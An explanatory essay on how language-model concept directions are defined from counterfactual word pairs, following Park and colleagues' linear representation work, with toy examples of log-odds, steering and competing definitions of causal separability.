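# Causal separability of concepts and the counterfactual-pair definition of concept directions

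## Word vectors, concepts and interventions

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's vector space that corresponds to one way in which texts can differ, such as male versus female, English versus French, or present versus past tense. Researchers usually look for one by taking pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", subtracting one word's vector from the other's, and checking whether the differences share a direction. If they do, researchers can use that direction to tell which value of the concept the model is about to express, and they can move the model's representation along it to change that value.

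The practice was in use before anyone gave an exact account of it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave such an account in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation, and they call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Their account uses some linear algebra and some terms from the study of cause and effect, neither of which requires much background.

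### From a context to a probability

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary of tokens is fixed. LLaMA-2, the model Park and colleagues used in their experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

The network turns the whole context *x* into one list of numbers, the context embedding λ(*x*). For each token *y*, the model also stores a list of the same length, the unembedding vector γ(*y*), which does not depend on the context. The token's score is the dot product λ(*x*)·γ(*y*), which the model computes by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Scores can be negative and do not add up to one, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing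 by the total of these powers over the vocabulary.

P(*y* | *x*) = exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)) / Σ exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y′*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *y′*

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a vocabulary of only four words, with the context "So long and thanks for":

| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | .44 |
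| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | .33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | .15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | .08 |

Often only two of the tokens matter. To find out whether a model takes "I like Jackie Chan" as praise, Jurafsky and Martin suggest asking for the sentiment of the sentence and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The natural way to express such a comparison is by log-odds: the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Log-odds of zero mean that the two tokens are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by e. Under softmax the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, and what remains is simple:

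log [P("queen" | *x*) / P("king" | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·γ("queen") − λ(*x*)·γ("king") = λ(*x*)·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

In the four-word example, the log-odds of "all" over "the" are 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. This makes "all" e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely as "the", which agrees with the probabilities .44 and .33 up to rounding. The choice between "king" and "queen" therefore depends on the context only through its dot product with the pair's difference vector.

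Another reason to work with differences is that the position of a single word's unembedding vector is partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector in the model would shift every score in a given context by the same amount. Softmax would cancel this shift, so no probability would change. The difference between any two unembedding vectors would also stay the same.

(A warning about words: Jurafsky and Martin, like most people in the field, call the raw scores "logits". In statistics a logit is a log-odds, and Park and colleagues use it that way. "Score" and "log-odds" avoid the muddle.)

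### Direction, angle and a model with two coordinates

Real models use vectors with thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show the geometry. Suppose a tiny model has these unembedding vectors: "man" (1, 1), "woman" (1, 3), "king" (2, 2), "queen" (2, 5), and the French word for king, "roi", (5, 2). If we subtract entry by entry, "woman" minus "man" is (0, 2) and "queen" minus "king" is (0, 3). These differences have different lengths but the same direction, straight up. "Roi" minus "king" is (3, 0), which points to the right.

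Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, ignoring their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (orthogonal, or at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The two gender differences have a cosine similarity of 1. Reversing one of them, by taking "king" minus "queen", changes it to −1, so the order of subtraction matters. If "aunt" minus "uncle" were (1, 2), its cosine similarity with (0, 2) would be 4 / (2 × √5), or about 0.89, which is close to the shared direction but not exactly aligned with it. The gender and language differences have a dot product of 0, so they are orthogonal.

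With a context embedding of (−0.5, −0.4), this model's log-odds are −0.4 × 3 = −1.2 for "queen" over "king" and −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 for "roi" over "king", so the context favours an English word for a man. Adding (0, 1) to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 3, to 1.8. If the next token is one of those two, the probability of "queen" rises from 23% to 86%. The log-odds of "roi" over "king" stay at −1.5 because (0, 1) has a dot product of zero with (3, 0). If "roi" were at (5, 3) instead, its difference from "king" would be (3, 1), and the same shift towards the feminine would also make French more likely.

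Training determines a model's probabilities but not the angles between its difference vectors. If we replace every unembedding vector (*a*, *b*) in the toy model with (*a* + *b*, *b*), and every context embedding (*p*, *q*) with (*p*, *q* − *p*), every dot product between a context and a token stays the same, and so does every probability. But the cosine similarity between the gender and language differences rises from 0 to 0.71. Park and colleagues make this point in general form, and therefore choose their own way of measuring angles, under which separable concepts are orthogonal.

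### From analogies to directions

The idea that such differences are meaningful goes back to word vectors much simpler than those of present-day models. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) recounted an earlier and somewhat surprising finding. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word vector is the one for "queen". Nobody designed the vectors to have this property. They came from networks trained only to predict words from other words.

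Mikolov and colleagues turned the finding into a large test by writing lists of word pairs, such as 68 American cities with their states, and joining pairs into questions of the form "*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?" This gave 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. The search for the nearest vector skipped the words in the question, and an answer counted only if it was the exact expected word, so synonyms were marked wrong. Their skip-gram method, which learns vectors by using each word to predict its neighbours, answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. Vectors from an older recurrent network scored 9% and 36%. These scores are well above chance, since each answer is chosen from tens of thousands of words, but *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) showed that they reflect both consistent differences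 between vectors and how near the words already are to one another.

The same four words can yield more than one concept. "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" suggest a direction for gender. *Generating particle physics Lagrangians with transformers* (2025) pairs the words the other way when explaining the method, and "king" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" suggest a direction for royalty. The concept a difference vector represents depends on which other pairs it is compared with.

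Researchers later moved from analogies to a general claim about neural networks, the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal activity. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The strongest form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. The survey lists several exceptions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, so the hypothesis has to be checked for each concept.

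### Three senses of "linear"

Even for a single concept, people have meant different things by calling it linear. Park and colleagues separate three senses.

In the *subspace* sense, which comes from word analogies, the difference vectors of all the pairs for a concept lie along one line. For example, "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" are multiples of a single vector, which represents the concept. Park and colleagues formalize this sense as their definition of a concept direction.

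In the *measurement* sense, a researcher can read the concept from the model's internal vectors with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries. For English versus French, the researcher collects contexts of both kinds and fits weights so that the weighted sum gives the log-odds that the next word is French. The weights then represent the concept. The results depend a lot on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy in classifying stones as black or white, but 99% in classifying them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

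In the *intervention* sense, a concept's representation is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's internal state changes the concept's value in the output and leaves other concepts unchanged. In the toy model, (0, 1) was a steering vector for gender. It acted on the context embedding, whereas difference vectors are built from unembedding vectors. In a real model, context embeddings and unembedding vectors lie in separate spaces, so a vector that works in one may not work in the other without conversion.

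None of the three senses obviously implies the others. Park and colleagues prove that they are connected under certain conditions, but the proof covers only the last layer of the network, where the context embedding is combined with the unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues object that researchers often cite the result to support work on earlier layers, where much steering takes place. They also note that some features have no natural pairs. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge, but no word obviously pairs with "Golden Gate Bridge" as "queen" does with "king".

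### Observing a difference and making one

Steering changes a model's activations, while a probe only detects correlations between those activations and a concept. Researchers who study causality have long distinguished intervening on a system from observing it.

Someone keeps ten basil plants, five on the windowsill over the sink and five on a shelf at the back of the room. By June the plants at the window are taller. They have had more light, but also more water, because whoever washes the dishes waters the plants within reach. Water is a confound because it differs systematically between the two groups and could account for some or all of the difference in height. Measuring the plants more carefully, or adding a hundred more and treating them the same way, would not separate the effect of light from that of water.

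An intervention would help. To intervene is to set one variable to a chosen value without changing anything that variable does not cause. The owner moves a plant from the shelf to the window and waters it as before. The sun also warms the soil, but the owner should not try to cancel this warming, because it is part of the light's effect. The light does not cause extra watering, so the owner keeps the water the same. Deciding what to hold fixed therefore takes some knowledge of what causes what.

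A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as how tall a particular plant that spent the spring on a shelf would have grown at the window. Nobody can observe the answer, so the best substitute is a near twin grown at the window, such as a cutting from the same parent, with the same kind of pot and the same amount of water. The comparison is less reliable the more the two plants differ in anything besides location.

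Texts present the same problem. Park and colleagues imagine a collection in which French text is disproportionately about men. In an invented example, 80 of 100 French sentences and 50 of 100 English sentences are about men, and the rest are about women. About 62% of the sentences about men are then French, against 29% of those about women. Each sentence has a vector whose first entry is 1 for French and 0 for English, and whose second is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The average vector for women minus the average for men is about (−0.33, 1). Its cosine similarity with the pure gender direction, (0, 1), is 0.95, so it looks like a good gender vector. But using it to steer text towards the feminine would also push the text away from French. A probe fitted to such a collection can pick up the same correlation. The remedy, like moving the plant in the garden, is to change a sentence about a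 man into one about a woman while keeping its language the same.

Park and colleagues build their definition on pairs of words for this reason. "King" and "queen" are meant to be like the twins, identical except for gender, so the mix of topics in French and English text should not affect the difference between their vectors. We can observe both words, unlike the two heights of one plant. But nobody created "queen" by changing the gender of "king". The words have their own histories and uses, and a researcher who pairs them assumes that they match in every other respect. Subtracting one vector from the other keeps everything that differs between the words, so the result represents gender alone only if that assumption holds.

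## Defining a concept direction by counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues must define what a concept is before they can define its direction. They treat the model's choice of a word as having two steps. The context makes some values of a concept more likely than others, and the value then helps determine the word. After "He is the", gender is probably male and language is probably English, and together they favour "king" over "queen", "roi" and "reine".

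Formally, a concept is an unobserved variable *W* that the context causes and that in turn causes the output. Park and colleagues took this idea from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023), a paper on text-to-image models. They consider only binary concepts and order the two values. For male ⇒ female, *W* is 0 for male and 1 for female, and female ⇒ male has the opposite direction.

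A language model computes a score for every token at once, rather than first choosing a gender and then finding a word to match. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) also places a concept variable between the context and the word, and describes this as "a minor departure from reality". The variable is best understood as a way to state what a set of word pairs has in common.

### From pairs of words to a direction

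*Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the words that would come out if we intervened to set *W* to 0 and to 1, respectively. In a sentence about a monarch these might be "king" and "queen", and in one about a film "actor" and "actress". Park and colleagues therefore treat (*Y*(0), *Y*(1)) as a random pair from a list. They also assume that the word always determines the value of *W*, so "king" implies *W* = 0. A researcher can then specify a concept by listing its pairs, and in practice this list is the concept's only definition.

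The concept direction, which Park and colleagues call the unembedding representation, is a vector γ̄ such that every pair on the list satisfies

γ(*Y*(1)) − γ(*Y*(0)) = α γ̄, with α > 0.

The scale α can differ from pair to pair. In the toy model of the previous section, γ̄ could be (0, 1), with a scale of 2 for "man" and "woman" and 3 for "king" and "queen". Doubling γ̄ and halving every scale leaves their products the same, so the definition fixes the direction of γ̄ but not its length. The scale has to be positive because if it were negative for "king" and "queen", moving in the direction of γ̄ would make the model more likely to say "woman" rather than "man" but also "king" rather than "queen".

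This definition is strict. If "aunt" minus "uncle" is (1, 2) in the toy model, no vector satisfies the equation for all three pairs, so gender has no direction in that model.

### The measurement theorem

If a concept has such a direction, a single dot product tells us which member of any pair the model prefers, and by how much. The proof takes the log-odds formula from the previous section and replaces the difference vector in it with α γ̄:

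log [P(*Y*(1) | *x*) / P(*Y*(0) | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·(γ(*Y*(1)) − γ(*Y*(0))) = α λ(*x*)·γ̄

Suppose the scale is 2 for the pair "king" and "queen" and 1.5 for the pair "actor" and "actress". The probabilities below are conditional on the next token being one of the two words in the pair.

| λ(*x*)·γ̄ | Log-odds, "queen" over "king" | Probability of "queen" | Log-odds, "actress" over "actor" | Probability of "actress" |
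|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | .69 | 0.6 | .65 |
| 0 | 0 | .50 | 0 | .50 |
| −1 | −2 | .12 | −1.5 | .18 |

The first equals sign in the derivation holds for any two tokens in any softmax model, including "queen" and "Tuesday". Everything specific to concepts comes in with the second, which is just the definition again. So the theorem is as strong as the assumption that the difference vectors line up, and that assumption is stronger than it looks. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, proved that two difference vectors are parallel if and only if the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every possible context. (They ignore any part of the vectors that never affects a probability.)

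The condition must hold in every possible context, even where it gives odd results. For their steering experiment, Park and colleagues wrote prompts such as "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", and kept only those for which the model ranked "king" first. Suppose the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −3 here. With the scales above, the log-odds of "actress" over "actor" must then be −2.25, although nothing about a deck of cards favours "actor" over "actress". Real difference vectors can hardly meet this standard exactly. Marconato and colleagues also point out that parallel differences need not be meaningful. The differences between pairs of random strings could also be parallel, and the model's probabilities would then show the same kind of symmetry.

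The theorem applies to one pair at a time. In slides for a 2023 workshop, Park and colleagues stated a stronger version, with the log-odds of the concept itself, computed from P(*W* = 1 | λ), on the left side of the equation. That version follows only if all pairs have the same scale. For example, at the same dot product of 0.4, the chance of a feminine word is 69% in a context about royalty and 65% in one about the theatre, so the dot product alone does not determine the probability of the concept.

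Park and colleagues tested the theorem on LLaMA-2 with the concept French ⇒ Spanish. They computed the direction from word pairs such as "année" and "año", then took its dot product with the embeddings of 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. As the theorem predicts, the dot product tended to be negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male ⇒ female direction did not separate the two groups. This shows that a direction computed from isolated words can be used to detect a property of running text. But the test is an easy case, since a French passage leaves little doubt about the language of the next word.

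### Contexts that differ in one concept

To steer a model, a researcher needs a vector to add to the context embedding, and γ̄ belongs to the other space. Park and colleagues therefore give a second definition, built on pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Call their embeddings λ₀ and λ₁. The pair counts if it meets two conditions:

P(*W* = 1 | λ₁) > P(*W* = 1 | λ₀)

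P(*Z* = 1 | *W*, λ₁) = P(*Z* = 1 | *W*, λ₀), for every concept *Z* that is causally separable from *W*

A vector λ̄ is the embedding representation of *W* if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄ for every qualifying pair of contexts.

In the monarch example, suppose the chance of a feminine word is 10% after "He" and 80% after "She". If 5% of both the masculine and the feminine words are French after either pronoun, the pair passes the test for English ⇒ French. If instead 10% of the feminine words are French after "She", the pair fails, because changing the pronoun also changes how likely a feminine word is to be French.

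Checking language alone is not enough, because the second condition covers every concept that is separable from gender, and nobody has a list of them. They probably include capitalization and perhaps the period of history, since "She" may well suggest Victoria where "He" suggests Henry VIII. Each additional concept disqualifies more pairs of contexts. If no pairs remained, every vector would satisfy the definition, because there would be no pair to rule it out. What the definition requires therefore depends on which concepts count as separable, which is the subject of the next section.

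When a suitable pair of contexts exists, the log-odds of "roi" over "king" must be the same in both, so λ₁ − λ₀ must have a dot product of zero with the language direction. Its dot product with the gender direction must be positive, since the odds of a feminine word went up. Adding λ̄ to any context embedding therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. This is Park and colleagues' intervention theorem, which they tested by steering. These two dot-product conditions can also identify λ̄, but only if there are enough separable concepts to constrain all the other dimensions. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, so that would take 4,095 further concepts, each separable from gender and each with its own direction, whereas the experiments used 27 concepts in all.

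Park and colleagues acknowledge that suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so they obtain λ̄ from word pairs using what they call a causal inner product. An inner product, such as the dot product, is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as orthogonal. Under a causal inner product, the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, such a product also converts γ̄ into λ̄. To find one, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary helps little in predicting a separable concept's value. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly helps predict whether it refers to a man. Many candidates satisfy this assumption. They choose the simplest, γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) describes how the entries of the unembedding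 vectors vary together across the vocabulary, but they say they have no principle for preferring it. Other papers use the same formula, including *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which predicts that independent concepts will be only approximately orthogonal. But a small product is weak evidence that two concepts are separable because, as Lee and colleagues note, this kind of rescaling can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

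### What has to be true of the words

The definition assumes that we can determine a concept's value from the output with certainty, but many words don't indicate a value. For example, the same workshop slides list "PhD" as a possible continuation of "He is the", and a person of any gender can have a PhD. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) account for such words in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* by dividing the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral tokens such as "friend", whose probability should stay the same when the gender changes. Tokens can also be ambiguous because some are both whole words and parts of other words. The French word "est" is also the first token of "estuary", so when the model outputs it we cannot yet tell which language it is writing.

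Clean pairs also have to exist, and both members must be single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no unembedding vector and "prince" has no partner. Even a pair of whole tokens can be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that "king" and "queen" could equally stand for a change from words in *k* to words in *q*, or for a step down in a deck of cards. Park and colleagues have a partial answer, because their list also includes "man" and "woman", which differ in neither of those ways. But adding pairs does not remove the card-playing part of the difference between "king" and "queen", and the definition requires that part to be absent, or at least to lie along the gender direction.

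Finally, the alignment has to hold for every pair. Park and colleagues expect it to hold only approximately in practice, and they estimate γ̄ by averaging the difference vectors. If the difference between "queen" and "king" is 2γ̄ plus a remainder *r*, the log-odds become 2λ(*x*)·γ̄ + λ(*x*)·*r*, and the theorem doesn't limit the size of the last term. If the first term is 0.8, as in the table, and the remainder contributes −1, the log-odds fall to −0.2 and "king" becomes the more likely word, with a probability of 55%. How well the direction works for real pairs therefore has to be tested.

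### Is it an ideal probe?

Park and colleagues suggest that γ̄ "might be viewed as an ideal probing representation" because a lopsided collection of French texts, like the one in the previous section, can bias a probe but does not affect a direction computed from word pairs.

The complaint about ordinary probes is fair. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that a probe can even succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. It too proposes counterfactual data as the remedy, such as an image of a dog edited into a cat, though such data are harder to obtain.

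But a direction computed from word pairs can give readings that reflect a correlation. Suppose the model has learned that French texts are mostly about men. Given a French context that leaves the gender open, it will rank "roi" above "reine", so by the measurement theorem the dot product with γ̄ must be negative. This reading correctly reflects what the model is about to output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the passage had mentioned a man.

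The choice of pairs can also introduce a correlation. Suppose the feminine word in every pair is also the rarer one, and the difference vectors are (1, 2) and (1.5, 3), with rarity along the first coordinate and gender along the second. These vectors are parallel, but their shared direction mixes gender and rarity. Park and colleagues could reply that these are not counterfactual pairs, since the words differ in more than gender. That is true, but recognizing it takes knowledge of the words, because the vectors would be aligned either way. I would therefore call γ̄ ideal only if the pairs differ in the target concept alone, which is in doubt.

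Park and two of the original co-authors have since become more cautious. Park, Nief and colleagues write that "it is unclear what makes an ideal probe" and assume that a good one is given. They also stress that log-odds are not probabilities. The odds of "queen" to "king" are two to one when their probabilities are 20% and 10%, but also when they are 0.2% and 0.1% and almost all the probability is on other words, and the measurement theorem cannot distinguish these cases.

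### Earlier layers and concepts without pairs

The proofs cover only the last layer. A vector from an earlier layer passes through further non-linear steps, so its dot product with γ̄ need not match any log-odds. This limitation matters because researchers mostly find the clearest linear structure in other layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and refusal, in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) works across layers and with multi-token names. It maps the vector for an entity, such as "Babe Ruth", at an earlier layer to the vector for its category, "baseball player", at a later one.

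Concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", need a different definition because there is no particular non-animal to pair with a given animal. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes a later extension that represents "is an animal" by a vector with a direction and a fixed length. It represents a concept with several values by the shape that the vectors of those values span. The extension relies less on pairs, but Lee and colleagues note that it still requires the concepts to be causally separable.

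Truthfulness has an opposite, but word pairs can't capture the contrast, because falsehood belongs to a whole statement, such as "The earth is flat", rather than to any single token in it. Nguyen and Leng therefore use neither word pairs nor causal separability. They define a binary concept as a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in an idealized space, and estimate it from pairs of prompts, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one. For each pair, they subtract one prompt's internal vector from the other's, at any layer they choose, and rescale the difference to length 1.

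They then assume that these unit differences scatter around the true direction μ according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The probability density of a unit difference *u* is proportional to exp(κ μ·*u*), where κ measures how tightly the differences cluster. The maximum likelihood estimate is the μ that makes the observed differences most probable. Multiplying the densities of *k* differences gives an exponent of κ μ·(*u*₁ + … + *u*ₖ), which is largest when μ points the same way as the sum, so the sum gives the estimated direction.

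Nguyen and Leng's method is close to a difference in means, except that it gives each pair's difference equal weight, whatever its length. For the differences (0, 10) and (1, 0), a difference in means gives the direction (1, 10), while their method gives (1, 1). In their experiments on truthfulness and utility, the two methods produced very similar directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, they found a direction from six example questions and used it to choose answers. Averaged over three LLaMA-2 chat models, the accuracy was 62.3%, against 60.7% for a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most. Asking the models directly gave 32.3%, or 47.2% with a better prompt. The direction is clearly useful, but the likelihood model probably contributes little to the result if a difference in means gives nearly the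 same vector.

The drawback of this flexibility is that any unit vector now counts as a concept. Only the choice of prompts connects the vector to truthfulness, and if the true answers share some other property, the estimate will include it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, identify a likely candidate for such a property: the true answer is often the one that the model already finds more probable. They trained some probes for correctness on questions where the correct answer was the more probable one, and others on questions where it was the less probable one, using the same labels. On the same new questions, the first group chose correct answers more often than a baseline that ranks answers by average token log-probability, and the second group did so less often than the baseline. Probes trained only on wrong answers, to identify which of two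 the model found more probable, still tended to select correct answers.

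## What it means for two concepts to be causally separable

For Park and colleagues, a vector that steers gender must not change concepts that are causally separable from gender. Their way of measuring angles also depends on causal separability. But the literature uses the term in at least three senses. In the first, every combination of the two concepts' values has an output. In the second, each concept produces its own part of the output. In the third, changing one concept leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Some pairs of ordinary concepts are separable in one of these senses but not in another.

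### An output for every combination

Park and colleagues call *W* and *Z* causally separable if the output *Y*(*w*, *z*), the word that would come out if we set *W* to *w* and *Z* to *z*, is well-defined for every *w* and *z*. Their example is gender and language:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king | roi |
| Female | queen | reine |

English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not causally separable. If the first concept has the value "French", neither value of the second concept, "English" or "Russian", fits the word. The only combination of values that fits any word is "English" for both concepts.

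Two concepts can be causally separable even if they are strongly correlated in text, as gender and occupation are, because the definition depends on which words exist, not on how often people use them.

It is less clear how many words must have counterparts for two concepts to be separable. "Queen" has a French counterpart and a masculine one, but many words lack one or the other. Most familiar concepts are separable if a single set of four words, such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", is enough, but few are if every word on a concept's list needs a counterpart.

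Some pairs of concepts have no set of four. The 27 concepts in Park and colleagues' experiments include verb forms such as "add" and "adding", and no word is the feminine of "adding". By the same reasoning, probably more than a hundred of the 351 pairs fail the definition. Yet most of the 351 pairs were nearly orthogonal under Park and colleagues' causal inner product, so near-orthogonality cannot be a sign of separability in this sense.

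### Outputs built from separate parts

An earlier definition comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, the paper on text-to-image models. Its authors, Wang and colleagues, take the output *Y* to be an image. They call it causally separable with respect to *Z* and *W* if there are unique variables *Y*_Z, *Y*_W and ξ, all computable from the image, such that

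*Y* = *g*(*Y*_Z, *Y*_W, ξ)

p(*y*_Z, *y*_W, ξ | *z*, *w*) = p(ξ) p(*y*_Z | *z*) p(*y*_W | *w*)

Here *Y*_Z is the part of the image that expresses *Z*, *Y*_W is the part that expresses *W*, and ξ is everything else. The function *g* assembles these parts into an image. It must be differentiable, and it must be invertible so that the image also determines the parts. The second line means that we can generate the *Z* part from the value of *Z* alone, and the *W* part from the value of *W* alone.

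Wang and colleagues need this condition to split the log-probability of an image into separate terms. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log-probability is then a term for *Z*, plus a term for *W*, plus terms that involve neither concept. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, use the gradient of this log-probability, called the score. The score gives the change in each pixel that would make the picture more probable for a given prompt. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each concept contributes its own term to the score, and a user can replace one term without changing the others.

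Sex and species show how this definition differs from Park and colleagues'. The outputs "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" cover every combination of the two concepts. But a buck has antlers and a man does not, so nobody could draw the part of a picture that shows sex without knowing the species. Pictures of humans and deer therefore do not split into a sex part and a species part.

Wang and colleagues tested this case on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They computed a sex direction by subtracting the score for "a doe on the grass" from the score for "a buck on the grass". They then generated "a portrait of a nurse", replacing the component of the score along this direction with the corresponding component for "a man". The sex of the nurse in the picture did not change.

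In another experiment, they took the sex direction from "a man" and "a woman". They set the nurse's score along that direction to the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and the portraits came out androgynous. So the method can change a nurse's apparent sex when the direction comes from humans. Still, the deer test is one illustrated failure with no success rate, and the model may have a poor grasp of "buck" and "doe". The test would be more convincing if the direction it used had turned a doe into a buck.

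Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which examined 46 vision encoders, networks that convert an image into a vector. They tested ten changes, such as two ⇒ three and clean ⇒ dirty, in different kinds of image. The number three appeared as a handwritten digit, as raised fingers, as dots and as rendered spheres. Within one kind of image, the difference vectors for a change agreed with one another better than chance in 99.1% of tests. When they compared the direction from one kind of image with difference vectors from another, the figure fell to 52.2%.

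The results varied widely between concepts. Dry ⇒ wet carried over in only 18.3% of tests, while dog ⇒ horse did so in 99.3%. As a possible explanation, Sonthalia and colleagues note that a horse has much the same shape in a photograph as in a sketch, whereas three fingers look nothing like the digit 3.

The results also varied between models. For two ⇒ three, a network trained on labelled images showed no detectable agreement in 8 of 12 comparisons between kinds of image. A CLIP model, trained on images together with text, showed some agreement in all 12, although its average cosine similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image. The four-cell definition cannot capture such differences, because whether a picture of three fingers exists does not depend on the model. One limitation is that the study paired images by how close their vectors were, so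 the two images in a pair could also differ in other ways, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

Wang and colleagues' formula excludes almost nothing when applied literally to single words. Unlike images, words have no pixels, so requiring *g* to be differentiable makes no sense. The parts of "doe" could be the labels "female" and "deer", and *g* could be a table that maps those two labels to "doe". Any four different words would then pass. A meaningful test needs a restriction on *g*. One option, suggested by word vectors, is to require *g* to add a vector for the first concept, a vector for the second and a vector for everything else.

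### Changing one concept and leaving the other alone

More recent papers often define separability by the effect of an intervention. In *When Language Representations Interact*, two concepts count as causally separable when an intervention on one leaves the other's probabilities as they were. Under this definition, verb form and gender are separable because changing "add" to "adding" has no effect on gender, and no feminine counterpart of "adding" has to exist. Sex and species are also separable, since making an animal female does not make it any more likely to be a deer.

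Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, states a related condition on the model itself, called causal selectivity. If ℓ is the vector for a context and ℓ̄_m is the direction for an attribute *m*, then for every positive α and every attribute *z* that is causally separable from *m*,

P(*z* | ℓ + α ℓ̄_m) = P(*z* | ℓ)

Xiong uses separability here to decide which attributes must stay constant, so we cannot also use the equation to determine which attributes are separable. We could instead define *z* as separable from *m* whenever the equation holds. Separability would then depend on the model and the direction, so the same two concepts could be separable in one model but not in another.

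Xiong's equation can also fail when a steering vector behaves as Park and colleagues' intervention theorem predicts. Suppose the next token is "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine" with a probability of 10% each, and "the" with a probability of 60%. A steering vector for gender triples the weight of "queen" and "reine" and leaves the other weights alone. "Roi" remains as likely as "king", and "reine" as likely as "queen", as the theorem predicts. But the weights now add up to 1.4, of which the French words have 0.4, so the probability of a French word has risen from 20% to 29%. The equation fails because the feminine words gained probability while "the", which is English and has no gender, lost it. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only words that are counterparts of each other.

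However, concepts whose values exclude one another can still look separable when judged by relative odds. For English ⇒ French and German ⇒ Spanish, all four combinations are empty, because no word belongs to both pairs of languages, except where spellings happen to coincide. Yet a model could raise the odds of French over English without changing the odds of Spanish over German. *When Language Representations Interact* compared 28 such contrasts among eight languages in three models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, apart from some overlap between related languages, and the paper treats this as approximate separability.

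*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) requires that the concepts be separated in a graph of how concepts depend on one another, and that every combination of values have a positive probability. The paper proves that, if the model has also learned the right probabilities, the change in the output vector from switching one concept is orthogonal to the change in the context vector from specifying the other. Mutually exclusive languages do not meet the second requirement, so the theorem does not cover them.

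### "Friend", "ami" and "amie"

The table applies the three definitions to the cases so far and to one more, the word "friend".

| Concepts | Every combination has an output | Each concept has its own part | Changing one leaves the other alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and English ⇒ French, for monarchs | Yes | Only if the word vectors add up | Yes |
| English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian | No | No | No, since French rules out Russian |
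| Sex and species, in pictures | Yes | No | Yes |
| English ⇒ French and German ⇒ Spanish | No | No | Yes, if only relative odds count |
| Gender and English ⇒ French, for friends | No | No | Depends on what gender is |

French has "ami" for a male friend and "amie" for a female one, while English has "friend" for both. If we used "friend" for both genders in English, the word would not determine the value of the gender concept, whereas Park and colleagues assume that it does. "Female friend" would not help, because it is more than one token. We also could not generate the gender part of the word without knowing the language, because the English word has no such part.

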